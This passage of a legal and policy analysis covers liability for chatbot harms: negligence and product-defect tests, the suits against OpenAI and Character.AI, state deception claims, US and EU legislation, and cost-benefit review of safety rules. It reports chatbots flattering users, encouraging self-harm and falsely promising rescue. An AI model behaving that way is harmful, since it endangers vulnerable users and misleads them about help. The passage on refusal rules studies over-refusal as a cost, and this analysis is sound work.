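Restoring an old model or disabling a feature protects future users but does not compensate anyone the chatbot has already hurt. Victims usually have to sue for compensation, and the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to prevent injuries. Most injury suits against American chatbot companies so far concern suicide, self-harm or delusions. These cases have an identifiable victim and often a written record of the conversation, so courts can handle them more easily than most diffuse harm.

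### Careless companies and defective products

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and causes an injury as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. If a crisis filter costs $2 million a year and would prevent one death a year, and courts value a life at $5 million, a company that leaves it out is negligent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they weigh the same things. In a chatbot case they would want to know what the company tested before release and which warnings it ignored. OpenAI's admission that it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though expert testers had doubts is the kind of evidence a plaintiff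 would look for.

Under strict liability, a company pays for injuries that a defective product causes, however careful it was. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how American courts arrived at this rule. In the 19th century, injured people could generally sue only the seller they had a contract with, so a driver could sue the car dealer but not the manufacturer. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) let drivers sue the manufacturer for negligence, but customers still had to identify the careless step in the manufacturer's factory. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued for strict liability because manufacturers were better placed than customers to prevent injuries and to insure against them. The court adopted the rule in 1963.

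Strict liability still requires a defect. A unit has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its design, such as a cola bottle with a hairline crack. This is rarely the problem with a chatbot, because the company runs the same model for everyone. A design defect is a flaw in the design, so every unit has it. A product can also be defective because the company failed to warn about a danger that users would not notice.

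A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes might not be an adequate warning if the chatbot encourages self-harm. A better warning would tell parents that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2025. The plaintiff would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what happened. This could be difficult. Sewell Setzer, for example, apparently knew that his Character.AI companion was not real, although a parent who read a specific warning might have stepped in. Sharkey points out that the duty to warn can continue after sale, so a company that discovers a new danger cannot rely on its original notice.

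### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, one of California's two tests for a design defect, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. One suit against OpenAI that fits this test well concerns Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in August 2025, aged 26. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents people suing AI companies, says ChatGPT had told him that describing imminent plans would lead to police intervention. It says he then described such plans for hours, but there was no human review system and nobody came. If this account is right, a jury could find without expert testimony that users would expect a promise of rescue to be true.

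The consumer expectations test is less useful when people have no settled expectations. California's courts reserve it for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience, and few people know how six months of daily conversation with a companion chatbot should affect a teenager. The test also protects users less as they learn to expect bad advice, which is a problem for a technology with a reputation for mistakes.

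Under the other test, known as risk-utility, courts decide whether the design's benefits outweigh its dangers, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, would require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey says most courts have not adopted that requirement, although a majority use some version of the test. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

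A plaintiff might propose that the chatbot stop role play and offer a human helpline whenever a user describes a suicide plan. The company could answer that this would cut off people who find the conversation helpful, and would sometimes interrupt novelists who are writing a fictional scene. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises the more technical difficulty that it may be hard to identify which part of the design produced a particular reply. Nobody programs a model's individual sentences, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words.

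Showing that another design is safer is probably easier than it sounds, because an engineer can run both versions on the same thousand conversations and count the dangerous replies without having to explain each sentence. OpenAI has published a similar comparison, in which an updated model handled difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm better than its predecessor. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove a defect, but California courts do in strict-liability cases.

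Even if a safer version of a chatbot gives fewer bad replies on average, that does not prove it would have saved a particular person. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieved others of liability, though with growing exceptions. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, OpenAI argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Under product law, misuse is a weaker defence if the company should have expected it, and OpenAI's own estimates suggest that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. Cases about violence against other people may be harder for plaintiffs to win. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360,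 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

### Courts split over products and services

Strict product liability applies only to products, while negligence covers both products and services, so companies have good reason to call their chatbots services. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, mostly in cases about social media.

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
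| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (chatbot) | Product, for claims about specific design features |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (social media) | Service, so only negligence claims reached the jury |
| Federal social media cases | Each feature considered separately |
| *Neville v. Snap* (Snapchat) | Neither category fits well; product claims could proceed |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (Facebook) | More like a service |

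In *Garcia*, Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI's owner, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead. National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Both descriptions are defensible, because the judge had to assume at that stage that the mother's allegations were true, and treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or appeal court could test the ruling.

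In *K.G.M.*, a young woman sued over social media features that she said had addicted her as a child. The court dismissed her product liability claims because the platforms are intangible and each person uses them differently, but in March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent.

SCOCAblog argues that the court confused the product with what people do with it. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and autoplay works the same way for every user even though the videos differ. This argument is persuasive for features such as autoplay or chatbot messages that urge users to stay, but less so for a chatbot's advice, which the model tailors to each user much as a doctor does. But a chatbot's words come from the company's own model, while most social media posts come from other users. SCOCAblog also argues that replacing human judgement with an automated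 system is typical of products, which would count against treating chatbots like doctors.

Sharkey would let a claim proceed when it concerns a risk of "grave, widespread harm", regardless of whether software is tangible. That test suits a chatbot with a billion users, but "grave" could exclude small losses even if millions of people suffer them.

The *K.G.M.* verdict suggests that plaintiffs can win without having a service legally classified as a product, if their injuries are serious enough for the potential damages to justify the cost of a long trial. To prove negligence, they usually need a company's internal records and expert witnesses. Strict product liability makes a case somewhat less expensive to prove, so the classification may matter most to people with smaller claims.

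### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from several counties. The plaintiffs' memorandum alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users and that ChatGPT has design defects, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, excessive flattery and constant encouragement to keep talking. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the original request covered eight of the suits, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

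Coordination lets lawyers collect OpenAI's records and question its engineers once for all the cases, while each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported it. Adam Raine's father and a bank suing over another death opposed it, and the order put their cases on hold until a judge took over the whole group.

The litigation is growing quickly. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Lawyers filed more suits in October, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), he had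 no history of mental health problems before months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering.

The court does not yet appear to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. The proceeding is officially titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service". Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit, but that decision concerned overlap with a state case, not whether ChatGPT was defective. The number of suits is therefore poor evidence of their strength. It is also a poor measure of harm, because it leaves out families who never saw the conversations or never called a lawyer.

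### States sue over safety claims

State attorneys general have avoided much of this uncertainty. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it is also seeking to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October.

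Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good reason, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. The states cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Their examples of harm range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

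Deception is easier to prove than a defect. A state generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers about something important to them. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that ChatGPT is a product rather than a service. The state can also act for all its residents at once, including those who lost too little to hire a lawyer. New Mexico used the same approach to win a verdict against Meta in March 2026, and Stan puts the total from social media verdicts at $375 million.

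A company can comply with deception law by changing its advertising without making its product safer. If OpenAI told parents plainly that ChatGPT was unsafe for a 13-year-old, the deception claim would largely disappear. Some parents would keep their children away, which is a benefit, but the evidence on warning labels suggests that many would not.

### Two American bills

Legislators could decide for themselves whether AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and create a federal right to sue for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. For most design claims, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and could have used a safer alternative. Deployers, the companies that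 build a model into their own products, could be liable if they substantially changed or misused it. Developers could not escape liability through their terms of use, and both victims and attorneys general could sue.

New Jersey's bill A5607 is stricter. It would give providers a "duty to ensure that use of their chatbots does not cause injury" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill also covers businesses that make someone else's chatbot available. Victims could recover their losses and lawyers' fees, and the state could seek $5,000 for each violation of the bill's specific requirements. An Assembly committee approved the bill in October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and sent it to another committee. A second New Jersey bill, A5090, has larger penalties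 of $20,000 but would excuse companies that made reasonable efforts to prevent the harm.

Read literally, A5607 imposes a broader duty than ordinary product law. A knife manufacturer does not pay whenever a cook cuts a finger, because a sharp knife is not defective. A chatbot provider that had to pay for every injury would be liable even without a defect, and it collects nothing for the injuries it prevents. Suppose answering questions about medicines saves 50 lives a year and causes five deaths. A company that had to pay for those deaths, and earned very little from the answers, might refuse all such questions. The requirement to prove a defect, which the AI LEAD Act keeps, is a reasonable protection against this. The New Jersey legislature could add that requirement and still treat chatbots as products.

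### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. A chatbot on a website therefore falls within the directive's scope, though its position under the EU's product-safety rules is uncertain. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

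Liability is strict, and the test for a defect resembles a consumer-expectations test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Under the old law, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left its control. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, a company whose faulty update makes a chatbot dangerous cannot escape liability by proving that the previous version was safe.

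The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The rule on complexity could help victims considerably when the product is a model that even its developers cannot fully explain.

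According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, victims can claim for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a user could sue over a diagnosed psychosis but not over loneliness alone. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination. A user who overpays tax because of a chatbot's mistake would have to rely on another law.

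The directive might not cover bad advice, even when it causes physical injury. Its recitals treat software as a product but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could use the same argument about a wrong dose of fever medicine. The victim could reply that a newspaper only carries an author's advice, while the chatbot's software produced the mistake itself. The victim's argument seems stronger, but courts will have to decide.

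The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help people sue over negligent use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while centre-right members think the AI Act is enough. The Act could not replace a liability law because its penalties do not compensate the person who was hurt.

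Britain still uses its version of the 1985 law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines products as "goods or electricity". It is unclear whether this covers downloaded software, and even less clear whether it covers a chatbot on a website. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether the Act suits digital products and AI. The review could bring British law closer to the new directive, but the question about information would remain unless Parliament expressly answered it.

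### Why small losses go unpaid

The economist Steven Shavell set out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when lawsuits are likely to control risks worse than regulation does. Four conditions matter:

- whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether it might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run.

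The first condition tends to favour liability for chatbots, because companies have the conversation logs and can change the product faster than an official can write a rule. Whether the second is met depends on the company. A large developer could pay damages for hundreds of deaths, but a small companion app might go bankrupt after one, and a foreign one might never pay.

Diffuse harm causes the most trouble for the third condition. If a company causes total harm *H* but pays for only a fraction *q* of it, its cost is *q* × *H*. The company will pay for a safeguard only if the safeguard costs less than *q* times the harm it prevents, although society would benefit from any safeguard that costs less than the full harm it prevents.

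Suppose a chatbot misstates a tax rule and ten million users each lose $200. Litigating each claim would cost $5,000, 25 times what the user could win, so nobody sues and $2 billion of losses go unpaid. Suppose the same fault also causes $100 million of serious losses, for which the company pays in full. The company then pays for 100/2,100 of the total losses, so *q* is about 5%. A $500 million safeguard that prevented all these losses would leave society $1.6 billion better off. But it would save the company only $100 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not adopt it. Small-claims courts cost much less than $5,000, but most of these users would not know they had overpaid.

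Serious harm can also go uncompensated if nobody can trace it. In the earlier example, a product that raises the suicide rate by 10% among its 100 million users causes 1,400 extra deaths a year. A court normally requires each family to show that the product more likely than not made the difference. Statistics alone would show only a 9% chance, because about one in 11 suicides among users would not have happened without the product. Without further evidence from the conversations, every family would lose and the company would pay nothing.

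Shavell's fourth condition, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. This advantage is small for a product with a billion users, since a testing programme that cost $10 million a year would come to one cent per user.

Liability therefore seems well suited to serious harm with a clear record, as alleged in Joshua Enneking's case, but badly suited to small or untraceable losses. Courts could correct for a low *q* by multiplying damages by 1/*q* in the cases that reach them, so a *q* of 5% would mean 20 times the ordinary damages. But the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and a multiplier has no effect if no cases reach court.

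### Pooled claims and public penalties

Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, are the traditional answer to small losses. A single suit for the ten million taxpayers that cost $50 million would use only 2.5% of the $2 billion at stake. Users have already proposed class actions against OpenAI over the collection of children's data and the review of private chats by outside contractors (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

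Privacy cases suit this method because a company may treat everyone's data the same way. Harmful advice is much less uniform. American courts generally allow a class action for damages only if the questions members share outweigh their individual ones. The taxpayers might qualify if the chatbot told everyone the same thing, but people who developed delusions had different conversations and medical histories. Companies can also block class actions by requiring customers to arbitrate privately, one at a time, a practice the Supreme Court upheld in 2011. OpenAI's American terms of use have included such a clause. The AI LEAD Act's limits on waivers might help, but Congress would do better to address arbitration explicitly.

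Even successful class actions pay few of the victims. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission found that 9% of people who received a notice filed a claim in the typical consumer settlement it studied. That is close to the 6% response rate for recalls of goods in consumers' hands. However, deterrence depends more on how much the company pays in total than on who receives the money.

New Jersey's bill takes a simpler approach by making the company pay the legal fees of users who win. That makes a $200 claim worth bringing even if it costs $5,000 to litigate, at least when the user is confident of winning. Separate lawsuits would be a wasteful way to handle ten million identical claims, but even a few thousand would give a company a strong reason to correct the fault.

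Public penalties don't depend on individual victims coming forward. A state that was certain to catch the tax error could deter it with a penalty of $200 per user. At $5,000 per violation, ten million violations would come to $50 billion, 25 times the harm, so a court or legislature would need to keep the total in proportion. Attorneys general also have limited staff and choose cases partly for political reasons. They may well pursue cases over teenage suicides, which private lawyers already take on, before a tax error that no private lawyer would take on.

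### Lawsuits that inform regulators

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, wants liability and regulation to work together, as they do for medicines. Lawsuits give a drug company a reason to look for risks that appear only after approval and to disclose them, and the regulator can use that evidence to change its rules. Sharkey thinks liability can fill part of the gap until AI has such a regulator.

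The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains which lawsuits Sharkey would allow once an AI regulator existed. *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision, bars most state product-liability suits over medical devices that have passed the strictest form of federal approval. Sharkey would allow a suit if it revealed a risk that the regulator had not considered. For example, if a regulator had approved a chatbot after weighing the danger of wrong medicine doses, a suit about an ordinary wrong dose would fail, but a suit showing that long conversations caused delusions could go ahead if the regulator had not examined that danger.

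The proposal gives companies a good reason to tell the regulator everything they know, because it would protect them from lawsuits only over risks that the regulator had considered. It also addresses Shavell's point about knowledge, since neither side has to predict every harm in advance. But offering companies this protection now would be premature. No American regulator reviews general-purpose chatbots the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews high-risk medical devices, and a brief check should not block a lawsuit.

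Sharkey also argues that a model's developer should sometimes be liable for products that other companies build with it. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of turbines and other ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, the developer of the model inside a talking toy bear could be liable along with the toy company. The precedent is narrower than Sharkey suggests, because it concerned maritime law and equipment that required the dangerous part. Still, the developer often understands the model's weaknesses better than a small toy company and is more likely to be able to pay damages.

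Settlements are the main obstacle to getting information from lawsuits. *Garcia* settled before a trial could establish what Character.AI knew or which of its features were dangerous. Families may sensibly prefer a certain payment to years in court, and companies often pay for confidentiality as well as to end the case. A legislature could let both sides keep the amount secret but require the company to give a regulator any safety evidence the lawsuit uncovered.

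## Trade-offs, speech and responsibility in general-purpose models

Some critics think product law is the wrong starting point for AI, however carefully legislators draft it. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that product rules count a technology's harms but ignore its benefits, and that they rely on a chain of responsibility that autonomous systems will break. Chatbot companies have argued separately in American courts that their products generate language, and that the Constitution limits the government's power over speech.

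### Harms and benefits from the same abilities

Regulators can judge a self-driving car by whether it crashes less often than a human driver. Leicht thinks such a comparison fails for general-purpose models because people want them to change many things at once, and some will improve while others get worse. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor could also make it useful to a criminal. If a developer can't remove the danger without removing the benefit, somebody has to decide how much of each to accept, and Leicht says product regulation offers no framework for that decision. When the family of an injured child sues, the company gets no credit for having taught a million other children algebra.

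Leicht expects politics to make this worse. Groups that fight scams will ask for rules against scams, biosecurity experts for rules about pathogens, and unions for rules about jobs. Each request sounds reasonable by itself, but most of the people who would benefit from the blocked uses don't know it and don't lobby. Leicht predicts piecemeal restrictions, followed by a backlash that removes the useful protections too.

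Harms and benefits are often easier to separate than this suggests. A company can leave a model's knowledge of chemistry alone and train it to refuse requests for poison recipes, or switch off a feature for children and keep it for adults. These controls are unreliable, as the teddy bear Kumma showed, but they mean that the choice is rarely between the whole model and nothing. A regulator can therefore estimate what harm a particular rule would prevent and what its costs would be, without adding up everything good and bad that a model does. American product law has required something like this estimate for decades.

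### The unreasonable-risk test

The Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot issue an ordinary safety rule just because a product hurts people. Under the U.S. Code, it has to consider the public's need for the product and how the rule would affect the product's usefulness, cost and availability. It must then find that the rule:

- is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury
- is in the public interest
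- has benefits that bear a reasonable relationship to its costs
- is the least burdensome requirement that adequately reduces the risk.

To ban a product, the commission must also find that no feasible safety standard would protect the public. Courts have summarized the central test as a balance. The commission may regulate if

severity of the injury × likelihood of the injury > harm the rule does to manufacturers and consumers

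This resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but it explicitly counts what consumers lose when a rule makes a product worse or takes it away. In theory, that answers Leicht's complaint about benefits.

Chief Judge Clark's 1983 opinion in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* showed how seriously a court could take the test. The case concerned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation that builders pumped into the walls of existing houses. The foam gave off formaldehyde gas, which irritates the eyes and throat and had caused cancer in rats. According to CPSC's *Commission To Propose a Ban of Urea Formaldehyde Foam Insulation*, more than 500,000 homes contained the foam, and the agency had received about 1,600 complaints. In 1982, after a six-year investigation, the agency banned the foam from homes and schools.

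The commission estimated that living with the foam for nine years added between 0 and 51 in a million to a person's risk of cancer. If three people lived in each of the 500,000 homes, the upper figure would mean about 77 extra cancers, a typical diffuse harm.

The court threw out the ban because the evidence did not support such a precise estimate. Officials had measured formaldehyde in 1,164 insulated homes, but 827 of them belonged to people who had complained, so the results did not represent the average home. The cancer estimate depended on one experiment with 240 rats, which breathed formaldehyde at about 180 times the average concentration in the homes. On irritation, Clark accepted that the complaints identified "a real problem" but objected that they did not show how likely it was.

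A chatbot rule based on today's evidence would probably fail for the same reason. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from people who had sought out a support group, much as the formaldehyde readings came mostly from homes where residents had complained.

When courts insist on good numbers, people can remain exposed to a possible hazard while researchers gather the data. Clark acknowledged that studies of 10,000 workers were unlikely to detect a cancer risk of about one in 20,000. CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* quotes the government's chief advocate as saying that the decision not to appeal implied no disagreement with the merit of the ban. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen. That makes the commission's worry look more reasonable, though it does not prove that formaldehyde from the foam was dangerous at the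 levels found in homes.

### Asbestos, window cords and the burden of proof

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suffered a more famous defeat under chemicals law. It spent ten years preparing a ban on nearly all uses of asbestos, under a statute that also referred to "unreasonable risk" and the least burdensome requirement. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The agency had compared a total ban with no further regulation, but had not calculated what intermediate measures, such as stricter workplace controls, would achieve. It estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. It had left lives saved after those 13 years out of its calculations, then used them to justify the cost.

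The judges also faulted the EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitutes. Some evidence suggested that cars designed for asbestos brakes would stop less well with other materials, and the plastic pipe that would replace asbestos pipe also had cancer risks. The court wrote that "a death is a death", whichever product causes it. This principle is sensible for chatbots too, since people who lose access to one can easily switch to another.

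*Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) reports that the EPA did not try again to ban an existing chemical under that provision in the decades that followed. In 2016 Congress told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though it must still consider them when choosing what to do about the risk. The EPA issued a new ban on the main remaining type of asbestos in 2024, 35 years after the first. But Rothschild's archival research suggests that the original ban could have passed a cost-benefit test if the EPA had used information it already had to put numbers on more of the health benefits.

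The Consumer Product Safety Commission has also found the burden heavy. In testimony to the US Senate, it counted only nine mandatory safety rules in 33 years that required a cost-benefit analysis. It had once planned a hundred standards between 1977 and 1982, according to Regulation's *Back-Door Rulemaking* (1984).

A court can vacate a safety rule even when it declines to review it especially strictly. In 2022 the commission effectively banned accessible cords on custom-made window blinds, after finding at least 209 cases since 2009 in which children had strangled or nearly strangled on blind cords. In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Pan, 2023), the court rejected the Fifth Circuit's view that judges should review such rules especially strictly, and agreed that the industry's voluntary standard was inadequate. It still vacated the rule,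 because the commission had estimated the cost for custom blinds from the prices of cheaper mass-produced ones and had given companies 180 days to comply, which 401 industry commenters said was not feasible.

The commission had also withheld the underlying incident reports, citing the victims' privacy. The court said the commission should have removed the sensitive details and published the rest. A regulator that based a chatbot rule on private conversations would face the same demand, even though such conversations are hard to anonymize.

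These cases suggest that Leicht's concern applies more to legislatures than to agencies. An American agency that ignores a product's benefits is likely to lose in court, but a legislature does not have to make the same findings. Congress banned padded crib bumpers in 2022 with a few lines of statute, and New York's legislators listed forbidden chatbot behaviour without having to show that this was the least burdensome option. Future legislators could choose to use the commission's test, and they would not have to apply it rigidly. Robert Adler, a former commissioner, told The Regulatory Review that cost-benefit analysis can help identify badly conceived rules but leaves out things like fairness and dignity.

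### A refusal rule with costs on both sides

Suppose parents ask a chatbot 20 million questions a year about children's medicines. Wrong answers lead to serious harm for 600 children, while good answers save another 400 from serious harm, for example by telling a parent to go to hospital at once. A rule that made the chatbot refuse all these questions would prevent the first 600 cases but no longer prevent the other 400, so 200 fewer children would come to serious harm. Millions of parents would also lose an ordinary, correct answer.

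Some of those parents would ask a different chatbot. If a quarter of the parents did so, and that chatbot caused harm twice as often but gave equally good warnings, it would harm 300 children and save 100, so the refusal rule would have no net benefit.

A narrower rule could require the chatbot to ask for the child's weight and check its answer against an official dosing table. Suppose this prevented 450 of the 600 cases and made the chatbot refuse only a million questions, which led to 20 missed warnings.

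| Rule | Harm prevented | Harm from lost warnings | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every question | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Refuse, and a quarter ask elsewhere | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Check the dose against a table | 450 | 20 | 430 |

All these figures are invented, but they show why the law requires a comparison with milder measures. A regulator that looked only at the first row might conclude that refusal was worthwhile, even though the dosing check would do more than twice as much good and inconvenience far fewer people.

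The harm from lost warnings is the hardest to estimate, because people don't file complaints about advice they never received. A company could estimate it with a randomized trial of the new safeguard. Until one does, regulators will tend to notice the children whom chatbots harm and overlook those they help, which gives Leicht's side of the argument an advantage.

### When a design rule restricts speech

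It is not settled whether the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the government, covers what a chatbot writes. A model has no constitutional rights, but the company that makes it and the people who use it might claim theirs. The company can argue that training a model to answer in a certain way is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's. Users can argue that they have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. The users' claim seems stronger. If a state banned chatbots from criticizing its governor, that would obviously be censorship, even though no human had written the sentences. In *Garcia*, the judge declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech, and the settlement left the question open.

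If the output is protected, how strictly courts review a law depends on whether it regulates content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech for its content. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. Most studies of companion chatbots have the same weakness. Laws that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its content face a milder test, under which the government needs an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

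Legislators therefore have good reason to regulate features, such as rewards for daily use, and to leave the content of conversations alone. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether an inspector could check compliance without reading the conversation. The inspector could check whether a chatbot cuts off a child after two hours or gives parents working controls, but not whether it flatters the child or gives bad advice about dieting.

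The line between regulating a product's design and regulating its content is not always clear. In 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law on addictive social media feeds but blocked a provision that limited minors' access to "like" counts, which it considered a restriction on content. A company might similarly argue that a chatbot's warm manner is part of its message.

By this standard, New York's limits on companion features are partly vulnerable. The state can probably defend the ban on telling children that a chatbot is human, because governments have long had the power to stop businesses from misleading customers about their products. The ban on flattery is harder to defend because it would punish opinions, such as a chatbot telling a teenager that a poem is wonderful.

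Required notices are easier to defend in court, since judges give the government more room to make companies disclose plain facts about their products. But notices are also among the measures with the weakest evidence that they work. A legislature that chose rules only for their chances in court could end up requiring many notices that do little to protect consumers.

The same objection can arise in a lawsuit, because damages can discourage speech as effectively as a fine. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book, partly to avoid discouraging authors. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

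A conversation with a chatbot about the meaning of life is more like the book, while a dose it calculates for one child's weight is more like the chart, and courts could reasonably allow more liability for the dose. Bhardwaj (2026) argues more generally that American courts should hold AI companies accountable for real-world harm, in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*.

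This is mainly an American problem. European human rights law also protects expression but expressly allows proportionate limits to protect health and the rights of others, so the European Union has more freedom to regulate what chatbots tell people.

### When weak rules on app makers backfire

A regulator that has settled on a rule still has to decide who must follow it. A provider may train the model while a much smaller company builds it into an app or a toy, and each can make the product safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that regulating the smaller company can make the product less safe, even though that company knows what the product is for.

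Their model has a regulator, a provider and an app maker. They act in the following order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the provider, the app maker or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The provider pays to bring the technology to a safety level *b*₀.
4. The app maker pays to raise it to a final level *b*₁.
5. Customers buy the product, and the companies share the revenue.

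Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, because customers pay more for a safer product. The cost of each company's contribution is the square of the improvement it makes, so each extra step costs more than the last. If the provider receives a share *s* of the revenue, the profits are

provider's profit = *s* × *b*₁ − *b*₀²

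app maker's profit = (1 − *s*) × *b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the app maker adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. The provider would profit less if it left the work to the app maker, who would still add only 0.25, because the product would be half as safe and bring in half as much revenue.

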